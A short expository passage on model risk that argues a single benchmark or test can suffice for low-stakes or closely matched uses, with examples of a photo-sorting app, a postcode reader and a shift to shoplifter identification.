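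Many products need no such programme. By the reasoning behind model risk, a single test may be enough if a mistake would do little harm and the user would notice it and could easily undo it. For example, if a public image benchmark shows that a phone app for sorting holiday photographs is usually right, its remaining mistakes will put a few pictures in the wrong folder. A computer chess opponent or a tool that suggests film titles needs no more evidence than that.

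A single test may also be enough for a somewhat more important product if the test closely resembles how the product will be used. A postal company that buys software to read printed postcodes can try it on 10,000 randomly chosen letters from its own sorting office. If the software misreads 20 of them, the company has a good estimate of the error rate and knows that most of the misread letters will arrive a day or two late.

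An exemption of this kind has to end when the use changes. If a shop uses the photo app's software to identify suspected shoplifters, the benchmark score stays the same, but a mistake may now lead to the arrest of an innocent customer.
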